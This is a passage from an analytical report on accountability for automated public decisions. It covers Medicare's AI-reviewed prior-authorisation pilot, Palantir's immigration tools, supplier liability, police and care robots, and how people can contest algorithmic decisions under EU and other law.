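Companies in the American Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) experiment have a financial interest in denying requests, whereas SAS had no obvious reason to want Houston's teachers to score badly.

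Traditional Medicare, the part of the programme the government runs itself, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. Since January 2026 it has made them do so for more than a dozen procedures in six states, including steroid injections into the spine. Doctors who don't ask have their claims reviewed before payment. Six private companies use AI to do the reviews.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, pays the companies a share of the saving when they refuse a request that does not meet Medicare's rules. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates that share by taking the average regional cost of the treatment and applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The companies earn nothing for an approval. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, contrasts this with CMS's payments to the regional contractors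 that normally process Medicare claims, which cover the cost of their reviews.

CMS has added several safeguards:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with another clinician.
- The company bears the cost of reviewing resubmissions and gets at most one payment per patient for each treatment.
- It loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds.
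- CMS audits the decisions and can cut payments or remove a company for poor work.

A company can still profit from wrongful refusals even if it has to return the payment for those that are reversed. Suppose it earns US$400 for each refusal that stands, and spends US$100 on further reviews for each one that a doctor gets reversed. If half of its wrongful refusals are reversed, it still makes an average of US$150 on each wrongful refusal. It would lose money only if more than 80% were reversed, so the audits have to provide most of the deterrence.

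According to a letter from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the regional contractor formally denies any claim for which the company refused approval, and the usual appeals then apply (congress.wiki, 2026). So a doctor apparently has to provide the treatment before appealing, without knowing whether Medicare will pay. Many will presumably resubmit the request or give up instead.

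According to Hanson, GAO found that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concludes that CMS had to submit the notice to Congress as a rule because it substantially affects patients and providers.

Decisions have been slow so far, and their accuracy is unclear. Companies are supposed to decide routine requests within three days. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. CMS also found that Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no decision letters, and in March it questioned patterns of denials by Virtix Health in Washington state. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said its clinical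 reviews were unaffected.

Hospitals in Washington also reported longer waits. In an April survey of 16 hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive in about two weeks. RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* cites average response times of 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's hospitals.

In Texas, the companies initially approved only 62% of requests, but the share rose to 84% after human review, according to *Washington Post* figures cited in a lawsuit and repeated by the medical society AASM. So more than half of the requests that were not approved at first (22 of every 38) were approved after review. The reviewing clinicians may have caught the software's mistakes, or doctors may have supplied missing paperwork. The figures do not show how many of the remaining refusals were right.

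Most of these details became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for the records. Cohen (2026) writes in the group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious, noting that CMS's letters to the companies do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. CMS could help settle the question by publishing the figures on refusals and appeals that members of Congress requested in a June letter (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026).

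CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of American health spending, and a company that earns the same fee whatever it decides has little reason to look hard for waste, so there is a case for the experiment. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year because few patients use these services. But most of the spending goes on skin substitutes for wounds, and KFF attributes its growth largely to rising prices, which refusing individual patients addresses only indirectly.

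In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress passed a temporary spending law without the ban. That law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to pass the ban.

### Palantir and immigration enforcement

Palantir has held contracts for the case management system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, since 2014. In April 2025 ICE added about US$30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. In its contract documents, ICE asked for help in choosing and prioritising people for arrest, a way to track people who leave the country on their own, and management of each case through to deportation. ICE did not hold an open competition, arguing that only Palantir could deliver the system without an unacceptable delay. This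 was partly because of the company's long experience with the agency, so its earlier contracts helped it win this one.

In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described ELITE, another Palantir tool, based on a user guide. The tool shows officers a map of people they might deport, with a file on each person and a score for how likely the person's address is to be current. If the score is wrong, armed officers could go to a stranger's home.

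Palantir says that it supplies software and processes data on its customers' instructions, and that customers control the data and decide how to use it. This accurately describes who orders an arrest, but a company that designs how software combines records and ranks addresses also influences whom officers find first, just as the designers of the Dutch system influenced student grants.

A person arrested by ICE has little chance to question any of this. An immigration judge decides whether the law allows the deportation, and it usually doesn't matter how officers found the person. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that even evidence from an unlawful arrest is generally admissible in deportation hearings. The federal Privacy Act, which lets people see and correct government records, covers only citizens and permanent residents. Congress and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland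 Security can question ICE, but in March 2025 the department cut most of the staff of its civil rights office. Palantir answers mainly to ICE, which wants the system to keep running.

### Suing the supplier

People harmed by a public system can try to sue the companies that worked on it. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants falsely accused of fraud through Michigan's MiDAS software sued agency officials and three companies. FAST Enterprises built the main system, SAS supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project.

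Constitutional due process does not normally bind private companies, but the claimants argued that these three had helped carry out a state function. In 2018 the trial judge allowed due process claims against the companies to continue. In 2019 a federal appeals court let the due process claim against the officials proceed. Both courts found the claims plausible but did not decide whether any company was liable. The state's 2022 settlement was in a separate case.

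Even if a court treats a supplier as part of the state, a claimant must still connect that company's work to the harm. In Michigan, one company might have written the code that compared the records while the agency chose the ten-day deadline for replies. Each of the three companies and the agency can blame the others. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* avoids some of this difficulty by relying on discrimination law, under which an employer's agent can be liable.

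European law makes some claims against suppliers easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence while protecting its trade secrets, and will presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company remains liable for faults that its own updates introduce.

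But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It leaves out purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The woman who lost her housing benefit could not use the directive to recover the money. If the loss led to diagnosed depression, she might have a claim for the illness, but only if a defect in the software, rather than the agency's choice of threshold, had caused the loss.

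A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered more of these harms. It would have given people suing under national fault rules access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still seek compensation under data protection law, which covers financial loss and distress, but they have to prove a breach of that law.

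### Better contracts and suppliers' objections

An agency can use its contracts to secure some protections that the law does not provide. Landau and colleagues propose requiring suppliers to make contestability a core feature of the system. The supplier could not use trade secrecy to block a challenge. It would keep records of each version so that the same facts give the same result when someone contests a decision months later. The agency would also plan how to stop using the system if people could not effectively challenge its decisions.

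Suppliers object that disclosure would help competitors and teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. Amsterdam's standard clauses for buying algorithms address much of this by giving an affected person an explanation of the decision and letting an auditor inspect the technical details in confidence. An agency that takes away someone's income has to be able to say why, even if a fraudster might learn something from the explanation.

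Access to code may also achieve less than either side expects. The expert in Houston saw much of the code and still could not reproduce a score. An auditor needs the data, the exact version of the software and a way to run it, so version records and a test copy are probably more useful than the right to read the code.

Shared liability is harder to negotiate. A supplier can fairly say that it should not pay for losses caused by a threshold the agency chose, and a company with a US$2 million contract could never cover losses on the scale of Robodebt. The agency could compensate the affected person in full and then recover part of the cost from the supplier, up to a limit, for miscalculations and undisclosed changes. The person would then deal with one body, and the supplier would still have a reason to test its work. Some small companies might not bid on those terms, and others would charge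 more.

The right to leave a contract is useful only if the agency can manage without the supplier. Houston was able to drop its contract with SAS fairly easily in 2016 because its supervisors were still rating teachers' classroom work themselves. An agency that has let its old process disappear would have to rebuild it first.

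## Robots that watch, advise or enforce

In almost every case so far, the affected person heard about the decision from a letter, an app or an official. A few organisations now use interactive robots to deliver decisions, or use robots to collect the information that later decisions depend on. Many of these robots are less independent than they look, and some serve mainly as publicity.

### Where robots were working in late 2026

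China has gone furthest with robots on the street. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes 15 wheeled robots that the technology firm SUPCON has stationed at junctions in Hangzhou since May. They look for cyclists without helmets, cars over the stop line and pedestrians crossing on red, and they give spoken warnings. SUPCON says there are nearly 50 such robots in about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year. Popa's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026) reports that human officers still handle enforcement.

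A walking robot from another company, DEEP Robotics, joined a patrol at the city's marathon on 1 November, according to *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026). InternetUA (2026) reported in October that this model issues no fines and that its use was still experimental. *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls China's use of humanoid police robots "largely symbolic" but also refers to "full-scale deployment" of police robots across several cities. SUPCON's figures are more consistent with largely symbolic use.

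In the Gulf, much of the news comes from exhibitions, and the robots shown there may never be put to use. In November Dubai's police showed a patrol robot that recognises faces and number plates (Ali, in *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*). Two months earlier, the United Arab Emirates' National Guard had presented robots for borders and crowds at an investment summit, according to Shartouh (2026), writing in Arabic for Sputnik. The word "robot" can also mislead. Borbon, in *Dubai Police deploys 36 robots as AI expands across operations*, describes the 36 robots as "RPA" robots, a term that normally means office software for clerical tasks.

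Elsewhere in Asia, the robot maker UBTech announced a contract in November 2025 to supply humanoid robots for China's border crossings with Vietnam, mainly to guide travellers and patrol. Singapore hopes to have humanoids working beside its officers by 2028 (AsiaOne's *Home Team aims to deploy first humanoid robot alongside officers by 2028* (2026)).

American police mostly use robots in emergencies. Kelly's *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada have Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Italy's national police and the Dutch defence ministry also have it. Patrol robots have been less successful. *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, by 404 Media and Proof News, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Most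 of the cancelled contracts were with Knightscope, a Californian company that now also provides human guards.

| Robot | Users | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPCON's T2 | Traffic police in Chinese cities | Spots violations, gives warnings, answers questions | Works by itself from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. while police monitor and dispatch it |
| Spot | Bomb squads and tactical teams | Enters dangerous places and sends back video | An officer with a tablet |
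| Knightscope's K5 | Property owners, cities, a few police departments | Patrols and records | Patrols by itself, but remote staff can watch and intervene |

In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari point out that one robot can switch between these kinds of control. A person facing the robot therefore can't tell whether anyone is watching, or who that might be.

Care robots are commonly small companions. In 2022, New York State began giving older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. South Korean local governments have handed out thousands of robotic dolls that remind people to take their medicine and can alert a care worker.

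### What a body adds to a score

Unlike a score in a database, a robot can physically block or injure people. In 2016, a Knightscope robot ran over a 16-month-old boy's foot at a Californian shopping centre. The company apologised but said that the boy had run into the machine.

Robots may also have an authority that a letter lacks. In the best-known experiment on this, now ten years old, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the volunteers had come in through. All 26 volunteers followed it, including those who had just watched it fail. The true share who would follow could be as low as about 89%, because the sample was so small. The researchers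 also did not compare the robot with a human guide, so people may follow any confident instruction when they see smoke.

In experiments on obedience, people obeyed robots less than they obeyed humans. Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba (2013) asked 27 people to do the very dull task of renaming computer files by hand. If someone wanted to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. After 80 minutes, 12 of the 14 people with the human were still working (86%), compared with 6 of the 13 with the robot (46%). Kerstin Haring and colleagues (2021) later used a tedious visual search task, and repeated it with people used to a strict chain of command. Participants obeyed robots for up to 11 minutes, but less than they obeyed a human.

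The effect of a robot's physical presence is less clear. In a 2011 study by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, people were more likely to obey an odd request to throw books in the bin when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on a screen. But Haring's team found only weak effects of physical presence, and Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found none when they had people decide whether to kill targets in a simulated drone strike. Their participants changed their decisions in most of the cases where the robot disagreed, although its disagreement was random.

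The experiments show that many people defer to a machine's advice, much as they do to a score, but the evidence that a physical body adds to this effect is mixed. None of the experiments tested a robot backed by a real police force. People who ignore a robot marked "police" may expect an officer to respond, and that expectation would give the robot authority regardless of its appearance.

Design can influence people in ways they don't notice. Berzuk (2025) argues in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that robots that smile or hesitate can trigger people's social instincts even when people know they are machines, which makes informed consent difficult. The World Economic Forum's *How can we design social robots* (2026) describes a survey of over 1,000 Dubai residents, who viewed physical robots more positively than avatars on screens. That preference is useful for a robot museum guide, but worrying if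 the robot also records visitors.

### Robots that collect evidence

Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, leased a Knightscope robot for its police. According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, the robot's system compares images with police databases of persons of interest and alerts officers to matches. It also logs signals from nearby wireless devices, which can be used to track their owners. Police can download its data for two weeks.

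An officer may stop a passer-by because a police robot wrongly matched their face with a wanted person's. The supplier built the matching software, the police department decided whose faces to look for, and the officer acted on the alert, so all three contributed to the stop. The passer-by meets only the officer and may never learn that a robot was involved. The department is the natural body to hold accountable because it chose the robot and the list of faces, but it can explain the stop only if it kept a record of the match. Deleting data after two weeks protects everyone else's privacy, but it may destroy the evidence before the passer-by complains.

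Knightscope claims that its robots cut crime reports in Huntington Park by 46% and raised arrests by 27% between 2018 and 2019 (WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds*). Without a comparison with similar cities, nobody can tell how much of these changes the robots caused. In Dublin, Ohio, a Knightscope robot that cost the city more than US$67,000 led to no arrests, tickets or criminal cases in under ten months (Knutsson (2026), in *Ohio robot cop retires after zero arrests*). The city concluded that the robot did not fully meet its needs, although a patrol robot might deter crime without leading to arrests.

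New York's police leased a Spot robot and returned it in 2021 after public protests. Critics objected to the cost and the surveillance, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called such robots "surveillance ground drones" that police were testing on poor communities of colour. In 2023, under a new mayor, Eric Adams, the police revived the programme and bought two. Public anger had held the police to account for a while, but it left no rule binding the next administration.

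Adams also put a Knightscope robot on night patrol in the Times Square subway station. The city ended the trial in 2024. Chen and colleagues cite repeated vandalism, little use of the robot's emergency button and worries about privacy. City leaders did not answer when Proof News asked why they had not renewed the trial, so New Yorkers never got a proper account of what it had achieved.

A robot used in care may watch someone who is at home all day. Dickinson, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 35 officials, experts, care providers and suppliers in Australia and New Zealand for *Exploring governance tensions of disruptive technologies*. There was no national plan for robots in care, so each provider was deciding whether to adopt them.

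The interviewees disagreed about how serious the surveillance was. Some thought it fair for an older person to give up some privacy in order to stay at home. One thought it acceptable for a daughter to know that her mother's living room is two degrees colder than usual, but not to act on it until the cold becomes dangerous. Another described a care home where sensors, including some on robots, revealed that residents were having sex. Someone told the residents' children, who tried to stop it. Sensors installed for the residents' safety had given other people power over them, even though they had done nothing wrong.

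One provider reported a 60% fall in hospital admissions after a pilot that monitored people at home with robots and other devices. Even if the monitoring caused only part of that fall, the benefit would be large. But Dickinson and colleagues did not interview anyone who lived with the robots, so the evidence on whether the benefit is a fair exchange for being monitored comes from the people offering the monitoring. The researchers recommend responsive regulation, in which regulators adapt to how providers behave and try persuasion before penalties. A clear first step would be to record who may see each kind of data and who may act on it.

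### Robots that deliver a warning or an order

SUPCON says its 15 Hangzhou robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped reduce helmetless riding and stop-line violations by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify this, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its questions. Cyclists may have learned where the robots stand and put on their helmets only there.

The company says the robots are more than 95% accurate, but many of their warnings could still be wrong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cyclists have no helmet, and the robots judge 95% of each group correctly. They would rightly warn 95 people and wrongly warn 45, so about a third of the warnings would be mistakes. A mistaken reminder about a helmet does almost no harm, but if the city later attached fines to the same detections, it would have to answer for thousands of false accusations. The supplier would be responsible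 for reporting the error rates honestly, and the police for deciding that those rates were good enough for fines.

Police officers may favour that kind of expansion. Chen and colleagues showed 1,194 Chinese officers two videos, one of a robot for public relations and community policing, and one of a robot for surveillance and criminal investigation. The officers preferred the second.

A robot can also give people a false impression of what it can do for them. In 2019 NBC News reported that a woman in Huntington Park had pressed the emergency button on the police robot because a fight had broken out nearby. The robot broadcast an instruction to step out of the way and rolled on. The button was not yet connected to the police, so calls went to Knightscope, the supplier. People would expect a machine with police markings to call the police, and the department was responsible for that expectation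 regardless of its contract with the supplier.

At other times a person acts through the robot, out of sight. Knightscope's remote staff can check the video, then call the police or have the robot announce a warning. Someone given an order this way doesn't know whether it came from software, a security guard or a police officer, although their duty to obey may depend on which. They also have no name or badge number to put in a complaint.

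### Robots and physical force

The clearest case of lethal force using a robot is also the one where responsibility is easiest to trace. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers. After negotiations failed, the police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards the gunman and killed him. Commanders approved the plan and officers carried it out, with no decisions left to the robot, so a court could have examined their conduct as it would a shooting. A grand jury later declined to charge them.

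Distance should make the legal test for force stricter. An officer who shoots often argues that he feared for his own life. A remote operator is in no danger and a robot is not alive, so force is justified only if somebody else is in danger and there is no better option. But the operator sees the scene through a camera and may misjudge it, and killing may feel easier from a distance.

San Francisco debated these questions in public because California requires elected bodies to approve the police's use of military equipment. In November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police use robots for lethal force in extreme situations. It reversed the decision a week later, after protests. Oakland's police had also sought permission for armed robots but backed down. Isaacs and colleagues still expect police departments to keep pressing for such robots. Several companies have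 developed or demonstrated armed machines, and police abroad have used robots equipped with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

The San Francisco vote is one of the few cases in this field where elected politicians decided before the machine hurt anyone. The reversal shows that a public vote gives people a chance to object to a particular rule while it is still easy to change. It doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, because a robot might save lives in another attack like the one in Dallas.

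Most police robots do not use lethal force. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police used the robot Spot to corner him and then arrested him with the help of tear gas. The operator, John Ragosa, told Kelly that the robot had stunned the man. This is about the strongest case for a police robot, since it kept officers out of the line of fire while a named trooper controlled it. The immigration agency ICE has spent about US$78,000 on a robot that can perform similar tasks and deploy smoke bombs. Whether someone can be held accountable as easily for that robot's use will depend on whether ICE records who operates it and why.

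### Whom people blame when a robot errs

People blame robots, even though a robot can't pay compensation or lose its job. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments in which 316 participants read about a dilemma where sacrificing one person would save several others. According to Tech4Future, people expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and blamed a robot more than a human for not making it.

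Blame also depends on how independent people think the robot is. Caleb Furlough and colleagues (2021) had people read about accidents involving humans and robots. Participants put little blame on a robot they believed a human was controlling, but they blamed an autonomous robot nearly as much as they blamed a human. A supplier or police force that exaggerates a robot's independence may therefore shift blame away from itself.

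Shared control can have the opposite effect. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants fatal crashes in which a human and an automated car shared the driving. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. This is how an operator can become a moral crumple zone. If a patrol robot misidentifies someone and the remote guard fails to notice, the public may mainly blame the guard and overlook the company that gave the guard 20 screens to watch.

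These were all written scenarios, and nobody had to decide on real compensation or punishment. We can learn from them whom the public is likely to be angry with, but those may not be the people who could have prevented the harm.

### Rules for police robots

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has proposed ten rules for police robots. Several of them answer problems in the cases above:

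- The law should list permitted uses, instead of leaving them to each police force.
- Police should disclose what a robot did in each deployment, what data it collected and how the incident ended.
- They should normally announce in advance where patrol robots will go, and why.
- Human operators should decide where a robot patrols and how it interacts with people, and the system should log their commands automatically.
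- Only human operators should hold two-way conversations through a robot, and they should begin by identifying themselves and their agency.
- Outside officials should carry out routine audits, and either victims should be able to sue or an independent body should be able to provide a remedy.

The rules would also require independent safety tests and limits on data. They would let a robot make some navigation decisions by itself, such as how to avoid an obstacle. The rule on conversations would not cover general announcements that police make through a robot in an emergency.

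The rule on conversations is the most useful addition to ordinary rules on police technology because it would give the person facing the robot someone to question and, later, complain about. In Huntington Park, it would have required a human to answer the emergency button. It would also forbid the Hangzhou robots from answering tourists' questions about parking, which seems excessive. A better rule might let software give directions but require an identified officer for any order, accusation or question about a suspected offence.

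Another proposal would require suppliers to be able to disable robots that police use illegally. Boston Dynamics already asks its public safety customers to explain how they will use Spot before it ships one. But a supplier has little reason to switch off a paying customer's machines, and few people would want a private company to decide what police conduct is lawful. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Kelly that people can't rely on a company's goodwill. A court or inspector could instead order the shutdown, and the supplier would only carry it out.

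The rules apply only to police, but shopping centres, car parks and other private owners also use many patrol robots. A guard who speaks through one of these robots can tell someone to leave and can share video with the police. The duty to identify the operator would be as useful for these robots as it is for police ones.

### Whether a robot could replace a police officer

Some critics doubt that a robot could ever do a police officer's job. An officer may deal with a family dispute, a noise complaint and a broken-down car in one shift, and no training data can cover everything that might happen. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI does well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside its training data. She did not expect this to change soon.

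Earlier patrol robots fit that description. One fell into a fountain in Washington in 2017, and another had trouble finding its way around San Antonio's airport in 2024. By late 2026 the machines were physically much better. DEEP Robotics' humanoid can climb steps of about 25 centimetres and is built to withstand heavy rain, and SUPCON's robots move between set positions at busy junctions without remote control. These are still narrow tasks, and nobody has shown a robot calming a violent quarrel. Open-ended work remains difficult, which is a good reason to test a robot on each task before relying on it. But progress on separate tasks makes it hard to argue from that difficulty that a human-like police robot can never be built.

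Whether such robots would be legitimate is a separate question, and it becomes more pressing as they improve. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argues that police misconduct often happens face to face, so reducing these encounters would reduce misconduct, and that robots could make policing more objective. The argument has some merit, since a robot doesn't panic or take revenge and can record everything. But people would still decide which neighbourhoods it patrolled and which offences it looked for, so a biased force could use a consistent robot to police one group more heavily.

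Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, supports using robots in situations that police have specified in writing in advance, but warns that overusing them would "further dehumanize police to the public". Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Digital Trends that companies sell police robots largely on the promise of good publicity, and he worries that treating them as fun novelties makes robotic policing seem normal.

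A more basic objection would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake. Police officers can refuse an unlawful order, or report it afterwards, as a Centrelink worker did over Robodebt, but a force of robots would do whatever its controllers commanded.

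## How an affected person finds out and challenges a decision

People can see a robot on a street corner, but they may not learn that software in an office has scored them until months later, if ever. The woman who lost her housing benefit got a letter, so she can begin a challenge, but a problem at any stage could stop her from winning. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts such problems into five types, shown here against the stages of a challenge.

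| Stage | How it can fail | Stewart's type |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The letter does not mention the score | Opacity |
| Reasons | The only reason given is "irregularities" | Opacity |
| Evidence | She learns that her score was 0.73 but cannot check it | Explanation without evidence |
| Appeal body | Nobody has the job of hearing her complaint | Evidence without a forum |
| Standard of review | Reviewers have no test for what counts as a wrong decision | Forum without standards |
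| Remedy | The agency admits the mistake and still does not pay | Standards without remedies |

Stewart uses opacity to mean not knowing the reason for a decision. A separate, earlier problem is not knowing that software played a part. The Dutch students whom DUO investigated, for example, usually did not know about its risk profile. Landau and colleagues want governments to tell the public before adopting a system, while people can still object to the whole idea, and later to tell each affected person that an automated process contributed to the decision.

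### A refusal over ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet appealed, relying on an Austrian exemption for trade secrets (Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025)). A federal court found that the firm had broken the law by explaining too little.

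The applicant had won but got no explanation. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* reports that the authorities declined to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already disclosed enough. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the disclosed data showed very good creditworthiness, which made the refusal more puzzling. The applicant went to another court, in Vienna, which asked the EU Court of Justice what a company in this position must reveal.

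In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the affected person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could, for example, say how far the result would have changed with different data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot bar access to trade secrets in every case, as Austria's exemption had.

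This ruling is useful, but relying on it can take patience. The Viennese court sent its questions in early 2022 and waited about three years for the reply, in a dispute over €120 a year. The right is also part of the rules on automated decisions, so an organisation can still argue that it does not apply because a human reviewer made the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, fills part of that gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system, even if an official makes the final choice. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and deciding who keeps essential public benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

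The article gives people no right to have the decision changed. It probably would not have helped Robodebt's victims, since the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so people may have to wait longer to use it.

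### Guessing at the rules for a Canadian visa

When official reasons are vague, people try to work out the real ones together. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. It can determine that a simple application meets the eligibility rules, and it passes the rest to officers. Officers make all refusal decisions, without seeing the software's analysis. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published impact assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

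The system uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions that an expert can follow, and government reviewers praised it for this transparency. But much of the supporting material is not public, and the department's assessment gives few details about which facts the software uses. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as little or none.

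None of this helped applicants much. One Reddit user's friend was refused a transit visa for layovers of about four hours in Canada on the way to Japan. The friend had declared C$1,500 for the stay, but the refusal cited insufficient assets. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Others compared cases to guess how large a bank balance to show, or whether having an American visa would speed up their applications. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused wanted them with her for the birth, and worried that another refusal would hurt their later chances. The department assessed refusals as reversible, but a visa granted after the birth would have come too late to give her the help she needed.

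The evidence is limited. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were about visitor visas, and Reddit users are not typical applicants. Neither the applicants nor people reading their posts could tell whether the software affected a case or an officer simply made a poor decision.

Governments often keep criteria secret to stop people from tailoring their applications, but these applicants did so anyway, based on rumours. Das and colleagues warn that this could lead to misleading applications and give officers more to check. Relying on rumours also favours people with common circumstances, since they can find others like themselves to ask.

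### Getting a better result or proving the first one wrong

Most of these visa applicants wanted recourse, which means changing something about oneself to get a better result next time. They were not seeking contestation, which means showing that the result was wrong and having it corrected. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse assumes the first decision was sound.

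In one hypothetical example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too much debt for her income. To add some numbers, suppose the bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. Aisha earns $5,000 a month, and the bank's records show payments of $2,250, which is 45%. But $500 of the $2,250 is for a car loan she has already paid off.

| | What happens | What Aisha gains |
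|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The bank says that her payments are 45% of her income and the limit is 40% | She knows why it refused |
| Recourse | She cuts her payments by $250 a month, or earns $625 more | She may get the next mortgage she applies for |
| Contestation | She proves that the car loan is gone, so the true figure is 35% | The bank should reverse this refusal |

If Aisha took the recourse advice, she would spend money solving a problem she did not have.

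Recourse advice is usually a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. The EU court suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet case. If the bank told Aisha, "You would have been approved with payments below 40%," she could discover the mistake by working out her own percentage. But several such statements can be true at once. The bank could truthfully say instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, and Aisha would start saving without learning about the car loan. Huang and Grote suggest a simpler solution to wrong data, in which the bank shows applicants what it has on file and asks whether it is correct.

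Discrimination is harder to expose this way, because advice on how to get a different decision concerns things people can change, such as savings. To show discrimination, an applicant needs to know whether the result would have changed if their race or sex were different, and a company that chooses its own explanations can leave that out. Testing one characteristic at a time may also miss discrimination. A system that rejects a Black woman might also reject a white woman and a Black man with otherwise identical applications, but accept a white man. Switching three characteristics, alone or together, gives seven combinations to check, and switching ten gives 1,023. Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a case worker to help them decide what to ask.

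### Enough evidence for a review, or for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review of a decision from evidence that is enough to overturn it. They consider a decision contestable if the affected person can get the first kind, which need only show a serious possibility of error.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) look for evidence that would justify reversing a decision and conclude that counterfactual explanations do not provide it. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant but would have accepted someone almost identical. There may be a good reason, for example if one is 17 and the other 18, since the law treats minors differently. Even if there is no good reason, the bank's mistake may have been to accept the other person. Freiesleben, Meding and König prove that an unjustified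 difference like this shows only that there is an error in the applicant's case or one close to it. That is a reason to review the file, but not to reverse the decision.

They think three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. The simplest is wrong data, as in Aisha's case. She has to prove the true figure and show that it changes the result, so she needs to see her data and a way to rerun the decision.

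A person can also present facts that the system did not use. A student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software might show handwritten notes and early drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts cannot increase the expected number of errors if the decision-maker uses them perfectly. People often don't, as when managers overruled a useful hiring test.

The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the training, and different choices produce different models with about the same accuracy. Suppose a bank trains 100 of them, and 60 would refuse an applicant while 40 would approve her. Since 60 models are wrong if she deserves the loan and 40 are wrong if she doesn't, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

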